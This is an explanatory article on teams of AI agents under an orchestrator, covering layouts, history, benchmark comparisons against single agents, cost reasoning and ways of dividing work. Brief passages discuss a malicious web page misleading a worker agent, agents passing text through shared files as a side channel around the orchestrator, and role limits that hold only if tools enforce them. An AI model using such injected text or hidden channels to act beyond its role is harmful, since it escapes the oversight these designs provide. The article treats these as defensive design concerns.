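# Dividing work among AI agents under one orchestrator: roles, communication limits, reliability and oversight

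## What an orchestrated team of AI agents is

An orchestrated team of AI agents is a set of language-model programs that work on one task under the direction of another such program, the orchestrator. The orchestrator divides the task among them, reads their results and decides what to do next, including when to stop. Developers use such teams to review large bodies of code, research markets and analyse companies, jobs that several people could also work on in parallel.

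In IBM's *When one AI model isn’t enough*, Aaron Baughman, an engineer at the company, says a single model works through a long job one step at a time and can hold only so much text in view. A team eases both limits because its members can read in parallel and each has its own space for text. But a team also reads and writes three to ten times as much text as one agent would need for an equivalent task, according to *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

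### Agents and the text they can hold

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a file edit, reads the result, and chooses again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop in three steps:

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of the run up to step $t$, which initially contains only the task. The model $\pi$ turns that history into an action $\alpha_t$. The environment $E$ (such as a search engine, file system or database) returns an observation $o_t$, and the program appends the action and observation to the history before the next step.

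The history therefore grows with every action, but a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Company filings of 150,000 words take up about 200,000 tokens before the agent has written anything. When the history exceeds the window, the system that Kim and colleagues describe shortens it, and the removed text no longer affects the agent's next action.

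Each agent in a team has its own history and context window, so what one agent reads reaches another only if someone writes it into a message or a shared file. A worker, often called a "subagent" or "executor", is an agent that carries out an assigned part of the work and returns a result to the orchestrator. The message that assigns the work is the brief, and the message that returns the result is the report. The trace is the full record of a run, including every message, action and result.

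AI Engineer's *Multi-Agent Systems*, an online textbook chapter, separates a role (a reusable responsibility) from an instance (the particular agent filling it) and an assignment (the work that agent currently has to do). Giving an agent a title such as "legal worker" changes its work only if the designer also changes its instructions, information, tools or checks. Workers with different titles may all run on the same model with the same tools.

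### One run, from request to answer

Suppose a manufacturer is thinking of buying a smaller competitor, and one of its directors asks a team of agents for a written recommendation. The team has an orchestrator and four workers, one each for filings, news, operations and legal matters. The company is invented, but the team's work is organized much like a run that Kim and colleagues took from a test of financial analysis. In that run, one worker covered regulation and news, another read securities filings, a third assessed operational effects, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

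The orchestrator works out from the director's request what the answer depends on: whether the company makes money, what outsiders report about it, whether its plants could handle more volume, and what obligations a buyer would inherit. It then writes four briefs. In the filings brief, it asks for revenue, debt and the largest customers over five years, names the documents to use, requires a page reference for every figure, and tells the worker not to value the company. Each worker starts with little more than its brief, and sees the director's request only if the orchestrator copied it in.

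The workers then run their own loops, perhaps all at once. The filings worker opens about thirty documents and sends back one page, mentioning in a single line that one customer brings in 35% of revenue. The legal worker reads the supply contracts and reports, among a dozen other clauses, that the largest customer can cancel if the company changes hands. Neither finding looks alarming alone, but together they mean that the company could lose about a third of its revenue soon after the purchase.

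Only the orchestrator has both lines in its context window, so only it can connect them. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the same situation in a code review, where a worker checking security finds a flaw that changes what the worker checking the architecture should conclude. The orchestrator has to recognise the dependency and pass the information on.

If it does, the orchestrator starts a second round. It asks the legal worker whether the customer has ever waived its right to cancel, and asks the news worker to look for any sign of trouble between the two firms. It reads the new reports, sends back any that don't answer the brief, writes the recommendation and stops. A worker may be wrong when it says it has finished, so the orchestrator still has to decide whether to accept the result.

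This example involves several design choices, which Kim and colleagues list as the orchestration policy: how the orchestrator combines results, whether it may overrule a worker, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and what ends the run. Memory matters in the second round. In the basic pattern Anthropic describes, a worker shuts down once it has returned its result, so a new legal worker would have to open the contracts again. A persistent worker would still have them in its history, along with everything else it had read.

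The run leaves a trace of six briefs, six reports and hundreds of searches and page reads. The director sees the recommendation. If the recommendation doesn't mention the cancellation clause, someone could use the trace to find out whether the legal worker missed the clause, left it out of its report, or reported it and the orchestrator omitted it.

### Communication and coordination

Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, in which agents pass messages to each other, from coordination, the strategic direction of what the agents do. In the purchase example, the filings worker communicates when it reports the 35% figure. The orchestrator coordinates when it divides the questions among four workers and when it sends the legal worker back to the contracts.

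A team can be good at sharing findings but bad at dividing the work, or the reverse. Four workers might exchange every finding promptly and still leave the pension liabilities unread because nobody assigned them. Or every part of the work might be assigned, but the worker reading the filings finds the figure that mattered and never passes it on. In a team with an orchestrator, a reader of the trace can examine the two problems separately because one agent makes the decisions about the work. When all agents talk to all others, each message may contain both a finding and an argument about what the group should do next, which makes the two hard to separate.

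### The layouts, and how many links each needs

In a star layout, every message passes between the orchestrator and a worker. Kim and colleagues call this layout "centralized" and compare it with a single agent and with three other kinds of team. Another option is a shared board, a common store that all agents can read and write. The counts below follow from who may write to whom, where $p$ is the number of worker pairs that may also talk directly.

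| Layout | Who exchanges messages | Links, 4 workers | Links, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Independent workers, outputs joined | Each worker sends to a joining step | 4 | 10 |
| Star | Orchestrator and each worker | 4 | 10 |
| Star with some peer links | As in the star, plus chosen pairs of workers | 4 + p | 10 + p |
| All-to-all discussion | Every pair of workers | 6 | 45 |
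| Shared board | Each worker and the store | 4 | 10 |

The figure of 45 comes from the formula $n(n-1)/2$. Each of ten workers can pair with nine others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. An eleventh worker adds one link to the star and ten to the discussion.

A single agent would work through the purchase question in sequence, first the filings, then the news, and so on. It needs no briefs or reports, and everything it has read stays in one history until its context window fills. Its success rate on the whole task, with the same tools and budget as the team, is the single-agent baseline for judging the team. Coordination overhead is the extra work the team does, as a percentage of the work one agent does. If a team takes 150 steps and one agent takes 50, the overhead is 200%.

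Independent workers have the same number of links as a star, but no agent at the centre reasons about their outputs. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the joining step pastes the outputs together without comparing them. The director would get four chapters, with the 35% customer in one and the cancellation clause in another. All-to-all discussion has no centre. The four workers would post their findings, read each other's and argue over several rounds until they agreed on a recommendation. A star with some peer links keeps the orchestrator in charge but lets, for example, the legal worker ask the filings worker directly how much revenue a contract brings in.

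The number of links between agents is a poor guide to the number of model calls. According to Kim and colleagues, calls in a star grow as $rnk$, where $n$ workers take up to $k$ steps in each of $r$ rounds, plus a few calls by the orchestrator. For a discussion of $d$ rounds, the term is $dnk$. In either arrangement, four workers taking up to 20 steps per round make up to 160 calls over two rounds. The links do show which agents have the most to read. In a star with ten workers, the orchestrator reads ten reports per round and each worker reads one brief, while in a full discussion among ten agents, each reads messages from the other nine. Messages between workers in a star must also pass through the orchestrator, which may shorten or drop them.

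With a shared board, agents write findings into a database, file or document and check it for anything relevant to their own work. The filings worker could read the legal worker's clause immediately. Anthropic notes that no coordinator has to route the finding and that the other agents can continue if one stops, whereas a star halts when its orchestrator fails. The drawbacks it lists are duplicated work and loops in which two agents keep responding to each other's entries, so the designer must include a stopping rule.

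Kim and colleagues left boards out of their comparison, arguing that the classical designs assume structured messages and so carry over less directly to agents that write ordinary language. That reason seems weaker now that Anthropic recommends boards for such agents when they need each other's findings. But Anthropic's guide gives worked examples without success rates, so it doesn't show how a board would have compared with the other five designs.

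Real systems mix these forms. According to the same guide, a common hybrid runs the whole job as a star but uses a board for one part that the workers share closely. A system's actual layout can also differ from the one its designers drew. Workers in a star often have access to the same file system. If they leave text there for each other in a way the designers didn't intend, they create a side channel, a route for information that bypasses the orchestrator.

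### Where the designs came from

The two main ideas are older than language models. Reid Smith published the contract net in 1977 and set out its full message format in *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980). In a network of processors, one with a task to give out acts as manager and broadcasts an announcement that briefly describes the task and states which processors are eligible, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Idle processors rank the announcements they have received and bid on one. The manager picks a bidder, which becomes the contractor, does the work and sends interim or final reports. The manager can also cancel the contract.

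Smith's example was a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. One processor announced a task open only to nodes with a sensor in a certain area. Another replied with its position and a list of three sensors, and the first awarded it the task and specified which two to use. Unlike in today's orchestrated team, no processor was permanently in charge. A contractor could split its task and become a manager in turn, and Smith considered it an advantage that no single failure could block the whole negotiation.

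When a manager had already chosen a processor, it could skip the bidding and send a directed award. An orchestrator does something similar when it sends an agent a brief, but Smith's contractor had to reply, either accepting or refusing with reasons. Some language-model teams lack this step. Meiklejohn (2026) points out in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8* that in MetaGPT, a 2023–24 framework that gives agents job titles from a software company, the Architect agent can specify an impossible interface and the Engineer agent will simply try to build it. He leaves open whether a formal right to reject upstream work would improve results or only add delay.

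The shared board goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system that Carnegie-Mellon University began in 1973. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues report in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that it handled a vocabulary of about a thousand words and interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly. Separate programs dealt with sounds, syllables, words and phrases. They communicated only by writing guesses on a common "blackboard", each with a credibility rating. A new guess could trigger any program whose conditions it met. For instance, a guess at a syllable set off the program that proposed words.

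Far too many programs were ready to run at any moment, because the system had to consider competing interpretations, such as "tell Bob" and "till Bob", at the same time. A scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one. So the original blackboard decentralised communication but kept much of the coordination in one place. Anthropic's version has no central coordinator.

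Language models revived these designs in a looser form, with agents exchanging ordinary prose instead of messages with fixed slots. AutoGen, which Qingyun Wu and colleagues introduced in August 2023, let developers program a conversation among several participants, with separate rules for how a participant replies and who speaks next, according to AI Engineer. By August 2025, products were using the idea. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists Claude Research, which coordinated several instances of one model, and Grok 4 Heavy, which ran several agents in parallel on the same task.

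Computertrends' *Dost bylo chatování, Anthropic a OpenAI chtějí, abyste jejich boty řídili* reported that, on the same day in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released tools that make the user a supervisor of several agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now offers more than one way to arrange agents. Its subagents report to the conversation that started them, forming a star-shaped layout. In "agent teams", an experimental feature that is off by default, agents can message each other and share a task list. Another option puts the plan in a script, so no model decides turn by turn what comes next.

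Product names don't reliably show how a team of agents is organized. Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns also has a pattern called "agent teams", in which members cannot easily share findings while they work. To judge such a system, it helps to know which agents can message which others and which can start new agents. On some platforms a worker can delegate in turn, like Smith's contractors, which turns the star into a tree. Development platforms now let users cap the depth of delegation, the number of agents running at once and the cost of a run, according to Exame's *Agentes de IA podem criar outros agentes* (2026).

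## Deciding whether one agent would do better

A team of agents is worth its cost only if it beats one agent with the same tools and budget. Developers often skip that comparison. Anthropic describes developers who spent months building an elaborate team of agents, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well.

### A comparison across six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues, researchers at Google and MIT, published a controlled comparison in December 2025 and later revised it. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as single agents and in four kinds of team: independent workers, a star, an all-to-all discussion, and a star with some peer links. The study covered 260 configurations, each combining a model, one of these five layouts and a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule). Four benchmarks had 45 configurations each, and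 the other two had 40 because Anthropic had retired one of the models by the time those were run. Within a benchmark, all configurations used the same tools and task prompts.

The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | The task | One agent | Star | Best team layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Answer an analyst's questions about companies | 0.349 | 0.631 | 0.631 (star) |
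| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information across several websites | 0.318 | about 0.32 | 0.347 (discussion) |
| Workbench | Handle email, calendars and other office work | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.664 (discussion) |
| PlanCraft | Craft an item in the game Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.282 | 0.346 (star with peer links) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported fault in real software | 0.522 | 0.506 | 0.511 (star with peer links) |
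| Terminal-Bench | Do system administration and similar work by typed commands | 0.344 | 0.278 | 0.350 (independent workers) |

Compared with one agent, the star nearly doubled the success rate on financial analysis, halved it on crafting, and did somewhat worse on terminal tasks. On the other three benchmarks, the difference was under two percentage points. Across all six, one agent solved 46.6% of tasks and the star 46.3%, so a designer who chose a star without knowing the task would have gained nothing on average.

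Kim and colleagues say that they gave every layout an equal budget, but other details in their paper make this doubtful. A single agent could take at most 10 steps per task, while the three workers in a star could each take 3 steps in up to 5 rounds, or 45 steps altogether. The star also solved nearly the same share of tasks as the single agent but had only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. Its gain on financial analysis may therefore come partly from doing more work. Its losses are harder to attribute to unequal budgets, because it had more steps available.

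### Why finance and crafting came out differently

The researchers compared traces from the two benchmarks at the extremes. One crafting task was to make a wall from a stone called diorite. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into a two-by-three grid and crafted the wall. In the star, one worker researched the recipe, a second checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The first two workers only added messages, because the lookup takes an instant and every agent can already see the inventory.

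In the finance trace, a single agent searched for merger news and got superficial results, then skimmed filings and spent its remaining turns on one source after another. In the star, each subject went to a separate worker, as in the company-purchase example, and every worker could start without another's results.

Two traces can illustrate a cause but are too few to establish it. The results for independent workers are slightly better evidence. That layout raised success on financial analysis by 57%, to about 0.55, even though it only pastes the workers' outputs together. It therefore achieved about 70% of the star layout's gain without an orchestrator, so reading more sources seems to have mattered more than coordinating the readers.

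When deciding between one agent and a team, whether the task's parts are independent is a better guide than how difficult the task is. Kim and colleagues scored financial analysis at 0.407 and crafting at 0.419 on a complexity scale from 0 to 1, but the two tasks had opposite outcomes. They also adjusted the scale to fit the teams' observed performance, so it couldn't serve as an independent prediction of that performance.

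### The 45% rule

In the same paper, Kim and colleagues report that adding agents stops being worthwhile once the single-agent baseline passes about 45%. The idea is reasonable because a better single agent leaves a team less to gain, while the team still has to write and read its briefs and reports. A team can gain up to 65 percentage points if one agent solves 35% of tasks, but only 10 if one agent solves 90%.

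The number comes from an equation that the researchers fitted to all 260 results. It predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents $n$, the single-agent baseline $P_{SA}$ and several measures of coordination. For the cut-off they use two of its terms:

$$0.040\,\log(1+n)\; -\; 0.236\,P_{SA}\,\log(1+n)$$

More agents help, according to these terms, as long as $0.040 - 0.236\,P_{SA}$ is positive. Setting it to zero gives

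$$P_{SA}^{*} = \frac{0.040}{0.236} \approx 0.170$$

The baseline here is measured in standard deviations from its average, so the cut-off is 0.170 standard deviations above that average. The researchers convert this to about 45%.

The 0.040 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Over that range, the cut-off would move from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it, even with the 0.236 held fixed. The conversion also looks slightly wrong, because the six baselines in the table average about 45.5%, and a cut-off above the average can't be lower than that. Finally, the calculation holds coordination overhead and efficiency constant while changing the number of agents, but in practice replacing one agent with a team changes all three together.

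The coordination measures also add little to the prediction. Kim and colleagues tested their equations on held-out results using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. An equation with only model ability, tools and number of agents scored 0.360. The full equation, with 20 parameters, scored 0.373, with a standard deviation of 0.170 across test rounds. They present the full equation as the best of the four they compare, but it ranks last by AIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters.

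The terminal tasks are a counterexample, since their average baseline of 34.4% is below the 45% line and the star still did worse. The two software benchmarks also have results for nine individual models, one more than the count of 260 includes. In the nine cases where one agent solved 45% or more, the star did worse every time. Below the line, the star did better in all three cases on SWE-bench Verified but only matched one agent on the terminal tasks, where each solved 29 of 120. A high baseline was therefore a fairly good sign that a star would do worse, but a star did not always help when the baseline was low.

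Even that is uncertain, because each case has only 20 tasks. One task moves the success rate by 5 points, the 95% interval is typically 20 points either way, and three of the nine losses are by a single task. Kim and colleagues report that their rule held in 94% of 16 cases, but the published results give that figure only if a win by any of the four team layouts counts. For the star layout alone, the rule held in 12 of 16. Someone building a team has to pick a layout beforehand, and the best of four noisy scores will often beat a low baseline by luck.

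The rule also has exceptions above the threshold. OpenAI's models solved 46.5% of the finance questions alone and 79% when arranged in a star. On Workbench, the discussion layout gained three and a half points over a baseline of 62.9%, and the researchers recommend it for such tasks despite their rule.

Kim and colleagues' robustness checks support less than their conclusion suggests. Results on the same benchmark tend to move together, so 260 results from six benchmarks carry less information than 260 independent ones. They recalculated the significance levels to account for this, and separately corrected for testing 19 coefficients at once. Only the main effect of the single-agent baseline passed both checks (p = 0.004 and 0.018). That coefficient is positive, which means that the other configurations tend to do well where one agent does well. Kim and colleagues treat it as confirmation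 that coordination brings diminishing returns, but that claim depends on the coefficient of −0.236, which passed neither check (p = 0.105 and 0.084). The finding that inefficient coordination hurts more on tasks with many tools passed the correction for multiple tests but not the one for related results.

For held-out configurations on the same benchmarks, the equation picked the best layout 87% of the time. It did worse with three newer models on web research. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it chose a star with peer links, which did worse than a plain star or a discussion. The plain star raised success from 45% to 48%, 36% to 44% and 34% to 48%, so the model with the highest baseline gained least. That agrees with the direction of the rule, though three models on one benchmark can't establish a cut-off. A baseline near or above 45% is a reason to demand better evidence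 before building a team, but the measured contrast between finance and crafting is a better guide than the exact percentage.

### The case for one agent

Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, argued against teams of agents before this comparison appeared. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a team copying the game Flappy Bird, with one worker assigned the background and another the bird. The first misreads its brief and makes scenery suited to Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves wrongly. Copying the user's original request into both briefs helps less than it seems to, because the request's meaning may also depend on what the orchestrator learned from a long conversation and its own searches. Yan therefore wants agents to share full traces.

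Even when both workers have the right context, the bird and the background may come out in different styles, because each worker makes small unspecified choices that the other can't see. Yan concludes that designers should by default rule out layouts in which agents act on conflicting assumptions, and the simplest layout left is one agent that does the whole job in sequence. If the history outgrows the context window, another model can compress it into the main events and decisions, though he admits this is hard to get right.

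His example is hypothetical, but a comparison at equal budgets supports part of the argument. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with five team designs on questions whose answers require several linked facts, giving each the same number of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer. Across two datasets and three model families, one agent matched or beat the teams unless something sufficiently degraded its use of the context. The paper attributes many earlier gains by teams to extra computation and context effects. The test used reasoning questions, though, so it may not capture the advantage of a team that can search thirty documents at once.

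Cognition has since partly changed its position. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still considers groups of agents fragile when they write in parallel, but reports success with teams in which only one agent makes changes and the others supply information or criticism. In one such team, a second agent reviews Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe, and works best when it has seen none of Devin's history. This is in tension with the earlier advice to share full traces. Yan argues that a reviewer with a short history reasons better and questions instructions that Devin simply followed.

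Cognition also lets one Devin split a large job among several others and combine their work. Yan calls free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction" and points out that well-known demonstrations of large teams, such as one that built a 100,000-line C compiler, had a simple test of success, which most software projects lack. Cognition sells these products, and the post doesn't compare their success rates with a single-agent baseline. The bug count doesn't show whether the same agent would have found those bugs by rereading its code with the same budget.

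Better models may reduce the need for workers. According to notes on jc-aiwiki, a third-party site, a speaker at a 2026 Anthropic workshop advised developers to fold workers back into the main agent as models get stronger, because the main agent can do more itself. The notes list two good uses that remain: running many agents in parallel on one problem, such as searching a large body of code, and reviewing work with a fresh context. This account is second-hand and gives no measurements of the trend, but it fits the conclusion that Cognition reached from its own products.

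### What a team can add

The finance results fit the argument for parallel search. Anthropic considers thoroughness the main benefit of searching in parallel, ahead of speed. Teams often take longer than one agent because they do much more work in total. Anthropic warns that if the orchestrator runs its workers one after another, the user pays for a team without any gain in speed.

A worker can also keep irrelevant text away from the orchestrator. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) notes that a long history slows an agent and raises the cost of each later step. In a customer-support example from Anthropic, looking up an order adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchase and shipping records to the conversation. A separate worker can read those records and return the 50 to 100 tokens that matter for diagnosing the fault. This works when the worker can tell in advance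 which details the orchestrator will need. If it can't, it may leave out the detail that explains the fault.

A single agent can address some of these problems. It can summarise its own history when its context window fills. For an agent with more than about 15 to 20 tools, Anthropic recommends first trying a tool that finds other tools as needed, which it says can cut token use by up to 85%. Anthropic also suggests giving specialised workers small sets of tools. Kim and colleagues found that coordination hurts most when there are many tools, but their experiment kept the tools the same across layouts, so it didn't test workers with smaller sets.

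Permissions are harder to separate within one agent. In Claude Code, each subagent has its own instructions, tools and permissions. In the purchase example, the news worker could search the web without access to the manufacturer's confidential plans. A malicious web page might still mislead that worker, but it couldn't make the worker open the plans. A single agent with both kinds of access has no such barrier. This protection can justify a separate worker even if the team solves no more tasks than a single agent would. The protection is only partial, because the worker's report still carries text from the web to the orchestrator.

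### What the extra tokens have to buy

Anthropic says a team of agents uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent, and attributes the extra to copied context, messages between agents and the summaries written for each handover. Kim and colleagues cite a higher figure from the company, 15 times, but that compares teams with ordinary chat. A single agent already uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, so by this figure a team uses a little under 4 times as many as a single agent. Costs can also rise unexpectedly. Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* notes that a single request can start many worker conversations, and recommends reserving that mode for work that justifies the expense.

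A rough calculation shows when a team pays. Let $c$ be the cost of a run with one agent, $m$ the team's cost multiple, $V$ the value of a correct result, and $P_T$ and $P_S$ the success rates of the team and the single agent. The team is worth its price if

$$(P_T - P_S)\,V > (m-1)\,c$$

In the finance results, $P_T - P_S$ is 0.282. If a single-agent run costs $1, using the team is worthwhile only when a correct answer is worth more than about $7 if the team costs 3 times as much, or about $32 if it costs 10 times as much. Many business questions easily meet these thresholds. On the crafting tasks, the team's success rate is lower than the single agent's, so no value of $V$ justifies using the team.

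The formula doesn't account for running the single agent three times, which a user could do at 3 times the cost. If each attempt on the finance questions succeeded independently with a probability of 0.349, the chance of at least one correct answer would be $1-(1-0.349)^3$, or about 72%, compared with 63% for the star. The real figure would be lower, since one model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions, and the user would still need a way to recognise the correct answer. Even so, beating one attempt doesn't show that a team would beat a single agent with the same budget.

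### An order for the decision

The checks below go from least to most effort. A designer can stop as soon as one agent does the job well enough.

1. Check whether any part of the work needs separate permissions. If so, give that part to its own worker, and apply the remaining steps to everything else.
2. Run one agent on a sample of real tasks, with every tool the team would have. With 20 tasks, chance can hide a large difference, so 50 to 100 is a better start. If the agent is reliable enough, keep it.
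3. Read the traces of the failed runs. A vague instruction or a missing tool would also hurt a team, so fix those first. If the window fills up or the agent confuses its tools, try summarising its history or loading tools on demand.
4. Ask whether someone could write the briefs for all the parts before any part is finished, and whether the parts only read or also change things. Keep steps that depend on each other in one agent, and let only one agent make changes.
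5. Add the smallest team that addresses the remaining failures, often a single reader or reviewer. Compare it on fresh tasks with one agent that may spend the same number of tokens, including on repeated attempts.
6. Keep the team if the improvement is worth its cost, and repeat the comparison when the model changes, since a stronger model may no longer need the help.

In a workshop by Anthropic (2026), participants took apart an inventory agent with 402 lines of instructions and reran their evaluations after every change. Testing after each change makes it possible to tell which one helped.

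For the company purchase, the manufacturer could first test one agent on several dozen questions about past acquisitions, using questions the manufacturer can already answer. Suppose the agent does well on news and operations but misses clauses and footnotes because its context window fills long before it has read all thirty filings. Summarising helps, but the summaries still leave out footnotes. The four subjects don't depend on each other at the start, and the workers only need to read. The manufacturer should therefore try adding a worker for the filings first, then add the others if they improve the answers further. The orchestrator should write the recommendation itself, since only it receives all the reports. A mistaken purchase could cost millions, so even 10 times the tokens would be a small expense if the team finds what one agent misses.

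Now suppose the manufacturer's payroll program has been paying some employees twice. An agent has to find the fault, change the program, test the change and correct the records. It can't write the correction until it knows the cause, which also determines which records are wrong. One agent should do all of this and keep everything it learns in one history. If the payment logs are very long, a worker could search them and return the relevant entries, and a reviewer with no knowledge of the repair could test the new code. Neither should edit anything, because a second agent making changes might delete the duplicate payments while the first was still using them to work out how much each employee owes.

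## Dividing the work and writing the assignments

A team working on the company purchase could divide its thirty filings, supply contracts and news reports by function, by portion of the material, by the context each part needs, or by permission. The division determines which facts reach the same context window, and therefore which connections a worker can find on its own.

| Division | Workers in the purchase example | What tends to go wrong |
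|---|---|---|
| By function | Researcher, analyst, writer, reviewer | A handover omits something the next worker needs |
| By portion | One worker per filing or contract | Nobody sees a link between two documents |
| By context | One worker for everything about customers, another for everything about debts | The designer misjudges which facts belong together |
| By permission | One worker with web access, another with the confidential plans | A worker can't open what it needs |

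### Dividing by function

When agents divide one job into stages such as planning, coding and testing, as companies often do, they lose information at every handover. Anthropic tried a software team with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and the agents spent more tokens coordinating than doing the work. A tester that doesn't know why the implementer chose a design can't tell a deliberate choice from a mistake. Anthropic therefore recommends that the agent writing a feature also write its tests. A separate reviewer can still help if it needs only the finished product and a clear standard, like the Cognition reviewer that worked best without Devin's history.

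Work can also be divided by specialism, with several agents examining the same facts. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* gives the example of assessing a loan. One agent collects the credit reports, accounts and regulatory filings. Four others then examine credit risk, market risk, operational risk and compliance at the same time, each with its own tools. None of the four needs another's result, so the team avoids most of the handovers that dividing work by stage requires. Specialists can also catch more problems. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends separate reviewers for security, speed and test coverage because a single reviewer tends to concentrate on one kind. Neither guide gives success rates for these examples.

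Specialists may reach contradictory conclusions, and Anthropic advises against running agents in parallel without a way to resolve the contradictions. The orchestrator must also send each request to the right specialist. Anthropic describes a business system in which a single agent has more than 40 tools for customer records, marketing and messaging, and often confuses them. Three specialists with about ten tools each choose the right tool more reliably. But a request to write to every customer whose contract ends in May involves all three subjects, and the orchestrator may send it to only one specialist.

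### Dividing by portion of the material

*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) assigned one worker to each document. It tested this setup on 102 questions about sets of academic papers or financial reports, with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of text per question. A coordinator that hadn't seen the documents turned each question into a list of facts to extract. Every worker received the question and the same list, searched its own document, and sent its findings to a model that merged them. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100.

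The team averaged 58.1, against 32.8 for one agent that searched all the documents together and 68.0 for one model that read them all in full. Separate workers therefore did better than a single searching agent, but reading everything was better when the documents fit in one context window. The team cost 38% as much as reading everything but used about 80% as many tokens, because most of the savings came from running its workers on a cheaper model.

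The results also differed by type of question. The team scored about the same as the full reading (42.2 against 42.7) on questions that required comparing the same few numbers across reports. It scored much lower (44.1 against 60.9) on questions that required a chain of reasoning across documents, although there were only 11 of these. In the purchase example, assigning one worker per filing should work well for five years of revenue figures, but would probably work less well if an amendment in one document changed the meaning of a clause in another.

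A designer can also let workers choose their own portions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares the two approaches on a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In one version, each agent worked alone on an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents chose where to look, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the agents with assigned parts found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the agents that chose where to look found 266 using 27 million.

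That overstates the benefit of free choice, because about half of the 266 were outside the core folders where the other agents had to look. Within those folders, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. The free group found only 12 of the other group's 21 flaws. Free choice suits a search in which any find is valuable. If the buyer needs to know that someone has read every contract, the orchestrator should assign the contracts, especially since agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices.

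### Dividing by context or permission

Anthropic now recommends grouping work by the information it requires and splitting it only where one part doesn't need the other's context. For example, separate agents can research Asian and European markets, or write two parts of a program that communicate through an interface agreed in advance. Parts that need constant discussion or depend on the same changing records should stay with one agent.

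The original division of the purchase fails this test in one respect, because it separated the largest customer's share of revenue from that customer's right to cancel. Dividing by context would give one worker everything about customers, including the sales figures in the filings and the supply contracts, so that worker could connect the two facts. But other workers would also have to open the filings to find debts or pension obligations, which raises the cost, and the designer would have to know beforehand that customer revenue and contract terms belong together. Anthropic bases its advice on systems it has observed, not on a test of the same team divided in different ways.

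Dividing work by permission protects data, even when it makes the work harder. A news worker without access to confidential files can't check a rumour against a contract. An agent's access can also be too narrow for its assignment. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) points out that an agent searching the web can't find information that exists only in a company's chat messages.

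These divisions can be combined. The designer should start with required permissions, which can't be traded for convenience. Within those limits, facts that affect each other should go to the same worker. If one worker then has too much to read, the designer can reasonably divide its documents and add a specialist where a general reader keeps missing the same kind of problem.

### Roles that the system enforces

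If a worker is told that it is "the reviewer" and must not edit files, the restriction holds only if the worker follows the instruction. If it has no tool that can edit files, it can't edit them even if it ignores its role. One way to check a design is to remove the job title and ask what the worker would still be unable to do. The document workers in the experiment by Akay and colleagues pass this check because each worker's search tool could reach only its assigned document.

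In Claude Code, a developer can define a role with a list of tools, and Claude Code restricts an agent-team member to that list plus, in some setups, tools for messages and shared tasks. Developers need to choose the list carefully, because a reviewer without a file editor can still change files if it has a command line. Members generally start with the lead agent's permission mode, which determines which actions need the user's approval, and the user can change a member's mode only after it has started. According to Anthropic, if the lead runs with these checks switched off, so does every member.

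Named roles can still help when they carry different instructions. Anthropic points out that a customer-support agent should be patient and sympathetic, whereas a code reviewer should be critical. With separate prompts, one agent doesn't have to switch between the two, but the prompts can't guarantee that each agent stays within its role.

### What Anthropic learned from its research system

Anthropic built an orchestrated team of agents for Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. The lead agent first saved its plan outside its context window, because the system cut off text beyond 200,000 tokens. It then directed its workers in rounds, as in the purchase example. At the end, a separate agent matched the claims in the answer to their sources.

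In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early agents also started 50 workers for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give every worker an objective, a report format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

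It also added rules on effort, counted in tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as one search):

| Question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| A simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| A direct comparison | 2 to 4 workers | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 workers | Depends on each worker's part |

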